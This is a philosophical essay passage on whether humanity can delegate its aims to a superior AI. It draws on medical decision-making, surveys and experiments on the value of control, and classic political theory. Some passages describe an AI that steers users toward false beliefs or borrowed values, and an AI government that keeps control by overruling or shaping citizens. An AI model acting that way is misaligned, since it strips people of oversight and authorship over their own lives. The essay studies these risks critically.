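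The operation is therefore better only for a patient who thinks death is more than 7.5 times as bad as incontinence. If two patients have the same tumour and the same surgeon, but one thinks death is 20 times as bad and the other thinks it is 5 times as bad, only the first should have the operation.

Experts estimate the changes in risk, and the threshold of 7.5 follows from those estimates by arithmetic. If a larger trial found that the operation lowers the risk of death by 3 points, the threshold would fall to 5, and the patient would have no grounds for insisting on the old figure. But the ratio she compares with the threshold, how many times worse death is than incontinence, is hers to judge. She could work it out by asking what risk of death she would accept to escape certain incontinence. If she would accept at most 5 per cent, she considers death 20 times as bad. The operation suits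 patients whose maximum is below about 13 per cent. A surgeon who simply tells her to have the operation has assumed her answer, perhaps without noticing.

However accurate a medical AI's risk estimates are, they are not enough to determine whether the patient should have the operation. But the AI might also predict her ratio from her past choices and then choose correctly without asking her. She has lost nothing if all that matters is that she gets the treatment that suits her, but if this is a choice that Raz would class as better made by oneself, she has lost something even though she would have chosen the same treatment.

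The prediction also assumes that she already has a ratio. Many patients have never compared death with incontinence, and they form a view by thinking about it and talking to people they trust. If she could reasonably have arrived at either 5 or 20, an AI that picks one is deciding for her, however well it knows her. Humanity seems even less likely to have an existing view to predict, because it has little practice in choosing its future as a whole and its members disagree about what they want.

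### Deferring about right and wrong

Perhaps, though, an AI could also be an expert on aims. But people find it odder to defer on morality than on matters of fact. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills describes a woman who enjoys eating meat. A reliable friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without considering the reasons. Many people think something has gone wrong here, though they wouldn't object if she had taken the friend's word for a train time. Sarah McGrath calls this *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). The deference is "pure" because it doesn't rest on the friend knowing more facts, for instance about slaughterhouses.

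One explanation is that we can't easily tell who the moral experts are. As McGrath points out in later work, we can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but we can check a supposed moral expert only against our own moral judgements. This would be a good reason to distrust an AI's choice of aims in practice, but it doesn't explain why anyone should object to an AI they already knew to be right.

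Hills's explanation does better on that point. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it and work out what to do in similar cases. Someone who has only taken another person's word for it can do neither, and even if she acts rightly, she doesn't act for the reasons that make the act right. A society that took its idea of justice from an AI might have excellent laws but be unable to explain why they were good. The AI could try to prevent this by explaining its reasons. People who understood the explanation and agreed would no longer be deferring. It would become clear who was choosing the aims only if people understood the explanation and still disagreed, because the AI would then have to overrule them or give way.

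David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that we should sometimes defer to another person's moral judgement, even if doing so seems odd. Suppose an official has to decide whether a military strike is justified, and she knows that a colleague judges such cases more reliably than she does. If she relies on her own judgement so that she can work out the answer herself, she increases the risk of wrongly killing people. Enoch thinks she ought to defer, even if she then lacks moral understanding, because the people who might be killed have more at stake than she does.

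This is a serious argument for letting a wiser AI decide some of humanity's aims, and it supports Adelstein's concern for digital minds. If an AI could judge better than we can what we owe digital minds, we would need a strong reason to make them suffer for our mistakes. But Enoch's argument is about avoiding wrongs to others, and many choices of aim are not mainly about that. The patient wrongs nobody by thinking death only 5 times as bad as incontinence. Humanity might have to choose between spending the coming centuries exploring other planets and spending them restoring its own, with enough resources to treat everyone fairly either way. There may be no moral mistake for an AI to prevent here, in which case deferring to it would gain little.

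The critic could also point out that some people defer to others about aims every day. Many religious believers accept a rabbi's or a priest's ruling on what is right and do not feel that they have lost control of their lives. The consistency argument has more force for them than for someone who asks experts only about facts. But believers usually accept such rulings because they share a faith with the person who gives them. They would not normally obey a stranger instead because the stranger reasoned better.

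### When the expert frames the choice

In the surgery example, the doctor supplies the risks and the patient decides how much each one matters. In real consultations, the doctor also decides which risks to mention. He may leave out pain, or the option of monitoring the tumour and operating later. If the operation lowers the risk of death from 4 per cent to 2, he can truthfully say that it halves the risk or that it saves 2 patients in 100. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues found a similar effect of wording when they asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer (*On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, 1982). Participants, including the doctors, chose surgery more often when they were given the chances of surviving than when they were given the equivalent chances of dying.

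Engineers frame choices too. A larger safety margin might make a bridge much less likely to collapse but cost as much as a new school. If the engineer settles the margin as a technical detail, the council never learns that it could have chosen between a safer bridge and a school. Aims also change as people learn what is possible. A patient may dread incontinence until she hears how others manage it, and her ratio may then double. So Christiano's citizens cannot give the experts a finished list of aims and leave the rest to them. An AI that drew up all of a society's options would in effect control its agenda, even if people voted on every item.

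The distinction is still useful. Two patients who hear the same account from the same doctor can choose differently because they want different things. A doctor can give the risk of death both ways, and a second doctor can mention what the first left out. For society as a whole, Christiano relies partly on people whose knowledge overlaps with that of the experts, such as politicians, policy researchers and members of interest groups. They need to understand only enough of the experts' work to notice when a choice about aims is being treated as a technical detail.

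The political philosopher Cristina Lafont is more worried about deference. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she accepts that citizens have to rely on others for a great deal, but she rejects blind deference, in which people must do as others decide and have no control over them. Medical ethics went through a similar dispute. O'Neill (2014), in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, describes critics who compared the traditional patient to a small child, who trusts her parents because she has no alternative and can't tell whether her trust is well placed. They wanted patients to be better informed and on a more equal footing with doctors.

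By this standard, a patient who doesn't understand her surgeon's evidence, like Hardwig's layperson, isn't necessarily deferring to him blindly. She can get a second opinion, refuse the operation or make a complaint, and other surgeons can find out whether he was negligent. Her ignorance would matter much more without these options. In practice, some patients can use them far more easily than others, so not all everyday deference to doctors deserves the confidence that premise 2 expresses.

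Another of Lafont's objections applies even if the people who decide are right. If a wiser group makes good laws without convincing everyone else, the others must obey rules that they think are mistaken and cannot regard as their own. She concludes that anyone who wants better laws must first persuade their fellow citizens, even though this is slow. Outvoted people in a democracy also live under laws they reject, but they can keep arguing and may win next time, whereas under an AI that simply chose well, winning the argument would change nothing unless the AI agreed.

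On the final-say version of the wish, an AI could do the bridge engineer's work for the whole planet and still leave humanity in charge, as long as people set its aims and could question and overrule what it did. An AI that chose the aims would be a greater threat even if it left all the engineering to humans. The direct version is harder to reconcile with relying on experts, because it is hard to call a bridge engineer's decisions unimportant.

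## Whether people who delegate feel disempowered

People can rely heavily on experts and still choose their own aims, but they may not be content to do so. Premise 2 of the consistency argument is that they are content, since on reflection they endorse everyday delegation and do not count it as lost authorship. Surveys of patients give some support to the claim that people endorse delegation. But in experiments, people give up money to make a decision themselves, which suggests that they lose something by delegating.

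### What patients want to decide

In the 2002 General Social Survey, part of a long-running study of American adults, 2,765 people answered questions about medical decisions. Of these, 96 per cent wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, and 52 per cent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor, so at least 48 per cent wanted both. A patient can leave the decision to her surgeon and still influence it. If she tells him that she dreads incontinence, for example, he has a reason to choose a different treatment.

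Other surveys give very different figures for the share of people who would leave decisions to their doctor. In *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction* (Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer, 2020), 71 per cent of 13,902 patients at a Chicago teaching hospital agreed that they preferred to do this. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, a paper on medical ethics, cites a similar figure for Americans with chronic conditions. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* describes two surveys that let people choose between an active, a shared and a passive role, and the figures in these are much lower.

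| Who answered | What researchers asked | Would leave it to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 2,765 US adults | Who should make the final decision | 52% |
| Just over 2,000 US patients with chronic conditions | Whether they agree with "I prefer to leave decisions about my medical care up to my doctor" | 69% |
| 13,902 hospital patients in Chicago | Whether they agree with the same statement | 71% |
| 3,312 Germans over 64 | Active, shared or passive role | 24% |
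| 2,383 US adults imagining that they have cancer | Active, shared or passive role | 8% |

The samples differ in age, health and country, but the wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. A patient who wants to talk a decision through with her doctor has no good way to say so if a survey only lets her agree or disagree with leaving it to him. *Patient preferences for shared decisions* (Chewning, Bylund and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 115 studies from 1980 to 2007 and concluded that the choice of measure affects the answers. In 63 per cent of the studies, most patients preferred to share decisions with their doctors. The figure was 50 per cent for studies published before 2000 and 71 per cent for later ones. Patients may have come to want more say, but researchers may also have changed whom they asked and how.

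*General healthcare preferences for people aged 50 and over in England* (Steel, Zaninotto and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey, which about 6,100 people answered in 2016 and 2017. It used a scale from 0, for people who prefer to make the final decision, to 10, for people who prefer to leave all treatment decisions to their doctor. The mean was 5.2, but answers varied widely, with about 34 per cent choosing 0 to 3 and 30 per cent choosing 8 or higher. After adjustment for age, sex and health, people with little education scored 1.5 points higher than people with a college or university education.

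That difference matters for premise 2. People who find it easier to follow a doctor's reasoning seem less willing to leave decisions to the doctor, so some of those who find it harder may delegate because they see no real alternative. Education might also teach people to value independence, or to say they do. The effect of illness is less clear. Steel and colleagues found that people with cancer were about a point less willing to leave decisions to doctors, but people with cancer made up only 3 per cent of the sample, and other research has more often found that cancer patients want a passive role.

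Many patients don't get the role they want in medical decisions. *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, reports that on average 60 per cent of patients had the role they preferred, and most of the others wanted more say. *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference* covers patients starting treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The largest group, 44.5 per cent, wanted to decide together with their doctor, but the most common arrangement in practice was to leave all decisions to the doctor. A critic who cites how often patients defer may therefore be counting many who would rather not defer.

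Still, the patients who want to delegate seem happy with it. In Chicago, 7 per cent of those who definitely preferred to leave decisions to their doctor later rated their care as fair or poor, compared with 14 per cent of those who definitely did not. Ruhnke and colleagues found a similar pattern after adjusting for age, education, health and other characteristics. This doesn't show that delegating made anyone more satisfied, because bad experiences with earlier doctors could make a patient both less willing to delegate and harder to please.

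Patients may also feel that a decision is theirs even when somebody else made it. *Shared decision making in surgery*, a review of what patients and surgeons prefer, describes a study of women with breast cancer who wanted guidance partly because they didn't trust their own ability to decide. They felt ownership of the surgeon's decisions because they could discuss the options with him and refuse his recommendation. This is close to the final-say version of the wish for self-authorship. It suggests that the surgeon is a poor model for an AI government that doesn't consult people or let them refuse its decisions.

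### What people pay to keep a decision

Patients' answers don't show whether they value deciding for its own sake. Someone may refuse to let a stranger invest her savings only because she expects him to lose them. To find out whether she also values making the decision, an experimenter has to know how much she thinks she would earn by investing the money herself and by letting him do it.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) does this with a two-player game between a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to run a project and can keep that right or pass it to the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses one of two versions of it and a level of effort, which equals the percentage chance of success. More effort costs more money. Both players do better if the project succeeds, but they may prefer different versions.

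Each player privately states which version and how much effort he or she would choose. The principal also names the lowest effort she would accept from the agent. If the agent's effort is at least that high, he runs the project, and otherwise she does. Like a seller who writes down her lowest price before opening a sealed offer, the principal does best to name her true minimum, whatever she expects the agent to choose. Her minimum is therefore the level of effort at which she would be equally happy to keep the decision or give it up.

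At that point, each arrangement amounts to a lottery, with known prizes and a known chance of winning. In a second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues showed the principal these lotteries without mentioning the game, and found out what certain sum she considered as good as each one. Let *C* be that sum for the lottery in which she had decided, *D* the sum for the lottery in which the agent had decided, and *I* the value she places on deciding. Since she was indifferent between the two arrangements during the game,

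*C* + *I* = *D*, or *I* = *D* − *C*.

If a principal thinks the agent's lottery is worth 117 points and her own is worth 100, she is willing to give up 17 points to decide for herself. On average, principals valued the agent's lottery 16.7 per cent more than their own. Most of them placed a positive value on deciding, and Bartling and colleagues found this in all ten versions of the game. That value was higher when more money was at stake, and also when the interests of principal and agent were more closely aligned. The effect of alignment makes it hard to attribute the result to fear that the agent would pursue his own interests. An agent who shares the principal's interests is about as close as a laboratory game comes to an AI that decides well.

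But the principal's choices also affected how much the agent earned, so some principals may have paid for power over another person. Bartling and colleagues quote Adam Smith's view that slave owners in a democracy would never abolish slavery, because they loved to dominate. People who want humanity to author its own future would be unlikely to welcome a love of domination as the explanation for that wish.

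*The Control Premium* (2014), by the economists Owens, Grossman and Fackler, is less open to this objection. Participants could bet on answering a quiz question correctly themselves or on a partner answering one correctly, and betting on oneself gives nobody power over the partner. Participants also estimated their own and their partner's chances of being right. If a participant put her own chance at 60 per cent and her partner's at 70, betting on herself for a $10 prize would cost her a dollar in expected winnings. Based on their estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of cases if they had cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to stay in control. Overconfidence doesn't explain this, because the calculation uses each participant's own estimates, even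 when they are overconfident.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot found a similar result in *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017). They let participants make simple choices themselves or leave them to an adviser, sometimes to win money and sometimes to avoid losing it. Participants kept more choices than was best for their earnings, even after allowing for how good they thought they were at the task. They also seemed to know that this was costing them money, which makes a simple mistake less likely, but they may have kept the choices because they enjoyed the task or disliked watching somebody else lose their money.

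These experiments count against one part of premise 2, that people see no loss in delegating. They also help explain why people delegate so much anyway. Someone who behaves like the average principal will hand over a decision when the delegate's result is worth more than about 1.17 times her own. A quiz partner may not be that much better than she is, but a surgeon certainly is, so she can value making her own decisions and still leave surgery, law and engineering to specialists.

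The critic can use the same figure, because an AI that governed twice as well as people do would easily pass the threshold. Larger stakes wouldn't obviously change this, since the value participants placed on deciding rose roughly in step with the payoffs. But the participants gave up one small decision in an afternoon and kept all the others in their lives, so the figure may not apply to handing government over to an AI.

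Another difficulty is that collective self-authorship means deciding together. When economists repeated the experiment with teams, those that agreed easily valued deciding much less than individuals did, and often hardly at all. Teams that disagreed valued it very highly. Humanity seems more like a team that disagrees, but a small team's wish to settle its own disagreement may have little in common with a wish for humanity to choose its future.

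### Politics and AI

Many people say they have no control over politics. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed nearly 60,000 adults in 30 countries in 2023 about their trust in public institutions. Only about 30 per cent thought their political system let people like them have a say in what the government does. Of those who thought they had a say, 69 per cent trusted their national government, compared with 22 per cent of those who thought they had none. These figures don't show which came first, since people who already distrust the government may conclude that it ignores them.

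The critic therefore can't claim that people happily delegate to governments the way some patients do to doctors. But people can feel unheard and still accept delegation. A voter may want representatives who listen to her without wanting to write the tax code herself. Her complaint would then support the final-say version of the wish but not the direct version.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about delegating 45 tasks to AI. The tasks covered nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person was given one task from each area and said how much of it an AI should do if it could do all of it. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of the answers, none of it in 16 per cent, and part of it in the rest. They were most willing to hand over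 travel and communication and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32 per cent of the answers were "none".

Trust in the AI was by far the best predictor of how much of a task people wanted it to do. On five-point scales, people who trusted the AI one point more wanted it to do about half a point more of the task. A similar difference in worry that life would become less fulfilling corresponded to less than a tenth of a point. How much the result mattered to people's long-term well-being or identity made no clear difference after controlling for the other factors. This is discouraging for the direct version of the wish, because it suggests that people hold back tasks mainly when they doubt the AI will do them well. However, few people think booking a flight makes their life their own, and nobody in the survey judged decisions about society as a whole.

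Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and humans keep the final authority. Some answers fit this description closely, such as one from a participant who wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. However, only 8.8 per cent of the usable descriptions of how the AI should work explicitly included a right to review, approve or overrule what it did. Many people might take that right for granted when they imagine software that books their travel, but their silence isn't evidence that they value it. The sample was also unusually friendly to AI. About 62 per cent had a positive attitude to it, and more than half used language models daily or more often.

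What people say about AI can also differ from what they do. AuntMinnie's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds* describes an Ohio State University poll of 1,007 American adults, in which 42 per cent were open to AI playing a part in their care, down from 52 per cent in 2024. Yet 51 per cent had used AI to make important health decisions without consulting a professional. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9 per cent had done this without being open to AI in their care. They may be inconsistent, or they may distinguish between an AI they consult and an AI somebody else uses on them, as someone who cared about control would have good reason to do.

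### Feeling in control and being in control

Even a perfect survey of how people feel would not show whether they have lost control, because they can be wrong about it. If nobody told the man in Yudkowsky's example about the AI that stood ready to make up any shortfall, he would feel that he had made his million dollars himself.

According to Healthcare Dive, 71 per cent of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the United States reported using predictive AI in 2024, while 46 per cent of adults weren't sure whether anyone had used AI in their care. Many of those uses may be harmless, since billing and scheduling were among the fastest-growing. But a patient who never learns that a program moved her down a waiting list can't feel disempowered by it, so her lack of complaint isn't evidence that she accepts it. Pew Research Center found that Americans want to be told when their healthcare involves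 AI.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives more direct evidence of a gap between feeling disempowered and being disempowered. The researchers used AI classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really her own, or with actions that didn't fit her values. An AI that tells a user her partner is manipulative and drafts her breakup message might do all three. The potential for severe disempowerment of this kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but was more common in those about relationships and similar personal matters.

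Users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to conversations in general. Their ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that they had actually adopted the AI's value judgements or acted on its words, and some users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have come to believe something false still rated the conversations favourably. This makes sense, because someone who holds a false belief without knowing it's false will think she learned something from the conversation.

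The evidence is limited because only some users rate conversations, and a classifier that reads a single conversation can't determine what the user valued before it or did after it. Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own models. Even if AI often misleads people in this way, that doesn't show that a patient who is satisfied with her surgeon has been misled, since she can ask other surgeons and will usually find out whether the operation worked. Still, the study undermines the assumption that if people like an arrangement, it leaves them in control.

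People can also feel less empowered than they are. A voter whose party has lost three elections in a row may feel powerless even though her vote counted as much as anyone else's. If feeling powerless made people powerless, every election would disempower roughly half of the electorate. The OECD's figures are therefore no better a measure of how much say people have than patients' satisfaction is of how much say patients have.

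A better test would be to tell people what others have decided for them, what the alternatives were and who benefited, and then ask whether they still endorse the arrangement. Their answers would be closer to a considered judgement. None of the surveys of patients did this.

### The case against relying on professionals

If people can be content without being in control, a defender of self-authorship has a reason to stop endorsing everyday delegation. Immanuel Kant's essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) also complains that it is comfortable to be immature, by which he means unable to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. If I have a book that understands for me, a pastor who has a conscience for me and a doctor who decides on my diet, he says, I need make no effort, and I need not think as long as I can pay. Kant blames laziness and cowardice, but also the guardians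 who have taken over supervising others. He says they first make people timid and then warn them that walking alone is dangerous, although people would learn to walk after a few falls.

Kant's examples are very close to the ones in premise 1, and he considers his readers' contentment part of the problem. He rejects giving up one's own judgement, but he accepts that an army officer must obey orders and a citizen must pay taxes, provided that they remain free to criticise both in public. A patient who asks why she should change her diet, finds the reasons convincing and then follows the doctor's plan has done what Kant asks. Kant's essay offers little help with the harder case of Hardwig's layperson, who can't assess the evidence at all.

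Kant asks whether a body of clergymen may bind itself by oath to a fixed doctrine in order to supervise the people forever. He answers that such a contract would be void, even if parliaments and peace treaties confirmed it, because no generation may prevent the next from extending its knowledge and correcting its errors. A person may postpone his own enlightenment for a while, but he may not renounce it for posterity. On this view, we can infer almost nothing from a patient's decision to trust her doctor about whether a whole generation may hand over humanity's future.

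The social critic Ivan Illich makes a broader attack in *Disabling Professions* (1977). He argues that modern professionals tell people what they need, whereas shopkeepers sell what they have in stock and craftsmen may make what customers ask for. Professionals can then prescribe what they say people need, and often prevent anyone else from supplying it. Undertakers, for example, became a profession in Illich's sense when they could have the police stop a burial they hadn't handled. As professions multiply, he argues, people learn to see themselves as bundles of deficiencies that only experts can put right, and they stop doing things for themselves and one another that they used to do well.

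In terms of the surgery example, Illich's charge is that professionals have moved from estimating risks to deciding how much each risk should matter. That does happen, and the patients who wanted more say than they got have grounds for agreeing with him. He is also right that satisfied clients don't refute him, since he thinks professions shape what their clients want. But this makes his view hard to test, because no survey could count against it if complaints and contentment are both signs of a disabling profession.

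The usual reply is that specialisation enlarges what a person can do. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Suppose a violinist could learn enough law in forty hours to write her own will, or pay a solicitor what she earns in five. If she pays, she gives up control over drafting one document but has 35 more hours for things she cares about more, such as music, her children or local politics. Someone with diabetes gains even more from specialisation, since she might die without the people who make insulin.

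This argument works well against anyone who would have people do everything themselves. It answers Kant only in part, because the violinist could spend her 35 hours letting other people think for her. Against Illich, it works better for insulin than for funerals, which families managed without professionals for a very long time. It also depends on the violinist still being able to find out what is in the will and change it, or learn to do without the solicitor, which becomes less likely as skills disappear. On balance, the defender has little reason to condemn everyday delegation as a whole, but good reason to stop assuming that it has no drawbacks.

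The reply from specialisation also helps the critic less with a handoff than he might hope. The violinist gives up a decision that matters little to her so that she can attend to others that matter more. After a handoff, people would have a great deal of free time, and many might gladly spend it on music. But they could not spend it making the decisions that had mattered most to humanity as a whole, because they would have given those up.

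## Handing over government

When a country elects a parliament, its people delegate far more than a violinist does when she hires a solicitor. They hand over decisions about their laws, their wars and much of their future. If they can do this without losing authorship, elected government is a much better example for the critic than the surgeon is. The defender of self-authorship then has to explain what elected government preserves that an AI government would not, or admit that people have already given up more than they think.

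### The ship and the assembly

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a ship. The owner, who stands for the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but he is slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors fight over who should steer, though none of them has learned navigation and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner, take over the ship, feast on its stores and call whoever is best at managing the owner a great navigator. The real navigator studies the seasons, stars and winds, and the sailors dismiss him as a stargazer.

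Few passengers would want to steer a ship by majority vote. But a navigator may know how to reach Egypt when the owner would prefer to sell his cargo in Sicily, and astronomy won't help the owner choose between them. Plato's answer is that the philosophers who rule his ideal city know what is good as well as how to get it. They are experts on where to go, like an AI that chose humanity's aims. The ship analogy then gives Plato much less support, because we trust navigators without supposing that they know where we ought to go.

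The Athenians treated politics differently from other skills. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates describes how their assembly sends for builders when it discusses buildings and for shipbuilders when it discusses ships. If anyone else offers advice, people jeer at him, however rich or handsome he is. But when the assembly discusses how to run the city, it listens to smiths, cobblers and merchants, and nobody asks who taught them. Socrates concludes that the Athenians don't think political virtue can be taught. Protagoras replies with a myth in which each craft belongs to only a few people, but Zeus gives everyone a sense of justice because cities could not survive otherwise. He adds that children learn justice as they learn Greek, from everybody around them.

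On Protagoras's account, the Athenians are consistent because they listen to everyone who has the relevant skill. But he admits that some people are a little better at justice than others, and an AI might be much better. A defender of human self-government who relied on his argument would have to concede once that happened.

Aristotle argues in Book III of the *Politics* that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. A householder judges a house better than the builder does, a helmsman judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook. Citizens live under the laws, so they can judge them even if they lack the expertise to draft them. Aristotle used this to support a limited role for the people, who would elect officials and call them to account but not hold the highest offices.

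An AI could govern on similar terms if people could dismiss it when they disliked the results, and the final-say version of the wish would allow that. But people can't always judge the results. A guest who enjoys her dinner doesn't know what it will do to her heart in thirty years, and many laws have effects of that kind, which a good AI would understand better than the people who live under them. People also need experience of other governments to know whether theirs could have done better, and after a century of AI government nobody would have that experience.

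### Whose acts a government's acts are

Thomas Hobbes held that whatever a government does counts as its subjects' own action. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), he compares a representative to an actor, who speaks words that belong to somebody else, whom Hobbes calls the author. If I authorise an agent to buy a house and he signs the contract, I have bought the house. Hobbes says a crowd becomes a single person when all its members authorise the same representative. They own everything he does if they authorise him without limit, and otherwise only what he does within his commission. Hobbes later infers that no subject can accuse his sovereign of injustice, because he would be accusing himself.

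On this account, authorship survives any delegation that people authorise, including a handoff to AI, which supports the critic's case. But Hobbes's author is someone who answers for an act, even if she had no part in shaping it. A politician who reads out a speech she has never seen is answerable for every word, though somebody else wrote it. People who want humanity to author its own future want to help shape it, and being answerable for whatever the AI decided would not satisfy them. Those born after the handoff would not have authorised anything.

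Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, also thinks authorisation is essential, but he sets a stricter standard for it. He imagines an AI called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, that draws up policies from data about the whole population. Politicians come to rely on its proposals. When one of them eventually ignores its guidance, with bad results, outraged citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru make all policy. It makes better laws than the politicians did and responds faster to changes in public opinion. Slater still thinks something is missing. He compares the citizens to an employer who has told her assistant to make important decisions for her. The assistant doesn't wrong her by making them, but she may feel that her own part is missing, even if she would have decided the same way.

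Slater concludes that a people remains autonomous only if it keeps authorising important decisions, regularly and with some understanding of the reasons for them. He doesn't say how often, but a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru would seem to fall short, since he thinks the public needs more than an occasional say. He counts voting for representatives as authorisation, which makes elected government acceptable. Many voters know very little about the laws their representatives pass, so existing democracies would also fail a strict test of understanding. Slater avoids this by requiring only that some people can follow the reasons and explain them to others. An AI that explained its proposals clearly and put them to regular votes could also meet that standard, so his argument rules out Landru but leaves a large role for AI in government.

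Jean-Jacques Rousseau was much less willing to let others act for the people. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argues that a people can transfer power but not will. It can want what a certain man wants today, but it can't sensibly promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow. He concludes that any law the people have not ratified in person is void. He says that the English think they are free, but are free only while they elect their members of parliament and are slaves as soon as the election is over. If he is right, the defender ought to object to almost every government on earth, and the consistency argument succeeds against her.

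A modern proposal tries to avoid Rousseau's difficulty with representation by giving each citizen a personal AI agent that predicts her judgement on every question and votes accordingly. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) grants that this could provide some virtues of participatory democracy with very little effort from citizens. But citizens would no longer take part themselves, so they would lose much of the chance to change their minds by arguing with one another, and their agents would in effect commit them to the opinions they would have held without that debate.

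Rousseau allowed more delegation than his remark about the English suggests. He let officials carry out the laws, provided that the people assembled at fixed times to vote on whether to keep the form of government and the officials running it. He also wanted an outsider of superior intelligence to draft a new state's laws. This lawgiver could propose laws but not enact them, and an AI might do the job well. But Rousseau expected that ordinary people would not understand the lawgiver's reasons, so he allowed the lawgiver to claim divine support. Citizens who ratified a constitution because they thought the gods had sent it would not meet Slater's condition.

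Rousseau may also give the defender less support than they hope. *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund, 2019) interprets him as saying that citizens are free because they live under the general will, which is part of what each of them wills, and not because they vote. On this reading, voting is only the most reliable way to find out what the general will is. In principle an oracle might do it better, and people would be just as free under the oracle's laws. If that reading is correct, a defender who agrees with Rousseau that citizens should vote in person needs a reason beyond his idea of freedom.

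John Stuart Mill considers a case very like the AI government in chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He discusses the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. He grants the despot superhuman mental energy and asks what would happen to everyone else. Mill argues that because people would have no say in their common destiny, they would have little reason to learn about it and would stop caring about their country.

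An AI might prevent this by giving people good schools, a free press and plenty of local affairs to run. Mill anticipated this reply, and argued that people with a free press will form opinions about national affairs and that sooner or later most of them will disagree with the despot. He must then give way, and so become a constitutional monarch, or else silence them or govern against their constant opposition. An AI that governed well would face the same choice. To keep control, it would have to raise people who had no serious views about their future or overrule people who did. It might hope to persuade them every time, but if they could never persuade it, their discussions would be more like lessons than politics.

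Mill was willing to leave some of the work of government to specialists. He thought a parliament of several hundred people was unfit to draft laws, and proposed a small expert commission to write them. Parliament could pass a bill, reject it or send it back to the commission. He thought the people should control the work of government through their representatives but didn't need to do it themselves. This arrangement is compatible with self-authorship on the final-say version, and an AI could sit on the commission. Rule by Mill's despot fails on all three versions because he makes the decisions, nobody can remove him, and nothing people do can force him to change course.

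### Knowing best and being in charge

In a passage of *Democratic Authority* (2008) quoted by Peter, David Estlund asks would-be rulers who claim to know best, "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone might know better than her neighbour how to bring up his children, but she has no right to take over. Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what governments should do, but denies that their knowledge gives them a right to rule.

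His warning against the expert/boss fallacy could mean that expertise isn't enough for authority, or that expertise has nothing to do with authority. Peter accepts only the first claim. Drivers already have a reason to use the same side of the road as everyone else, but they can't act on it until somebody picks a side. If a competent authority picks the left, it activates that reason, and its expertise is part of what makes its order binding. A financial adviser's advice activates no such reason. Peter also thinks that a government loses legitimacy if it ignores expertise available to it.

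But she thinks expertise can justify only limited authority in politics. On abortion, climate change or social services, the relevant facts and values are hard to establish, and people can often reasonably dispute what the experts claim. Authority then has to come from people's accountability to one another. For example, two people in a dispute can agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, although neither knows who is right.

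An AI that knew far more than we do might settle many of these disputes, so Peter's account could allow more rule by experts, which helps the critic. Some disputes would probably remain however much the AI knew, because people would still disagree about how to weigh economic growth against clean air. On Peter's account, people who are accountable to one another would decide these, though they could presumably agree to make an AI their arbitrator.

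Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, accepts that political experts exist but denies that we must obey them. He thinks the best argument for obedience is a version of Raz's, which says that obeying experts makes up for our own poor judgement. But obedience helps only if I can identify the expert, and what she wants me to do, more reliably than I can work out what to do myself. A government also has to rule nearly everyone, so most citizens must be able to identify the same expert.

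For many skills, we can recognize experts without being experts ourselves. I can tell whether my shoes fit without being able to make shoes, and people who disagree about medicine can see that one doctor's patients recover more often. Aristotle makes this point with his example of the dinner guest. But governments have to decide what we ought to do all things considered, which requires moral expertise. McGrath's difficulty then arises again, because I can check a moral expert only against my own moral views. People with different considered views will therefore choose different experts. They might agree more easily on who is unbiased or thoughtful, but too many people have those qualities for them to single out a ruler.

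Viehoff considers whether people could obey the right expert without recognising her as one. Small children do so when they obey their parents simply because they are their parents, and they benefit from it. But in politics, people who wanted power would acquire whatever mark of authority the public obeyed, whether or not they had the expertise. The public would be unable to notice if they lacked it, and the rulers would have no reason to tell them. An AI that people obeyed only because the constitution required it would raise the same worry if its judgement deteriorated.

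An AI might pass Viehoff's test on some questions. He allows that if I usually come round to your moral judgements after further thought, I have evidence that you reach the right view sooner than I do. An AI that talked to everyone could build up such a record with millions of people. It would have to bring them round with good reasons, though, because a very persuasive AI could build the same record without being right. Where people still disagreed after thinking carefully, those who rejected the AI's view would have no independent evidence that it had judged better than they had. On Viehoff's argument, its expertise would then give it no authority over them, even if it was right.

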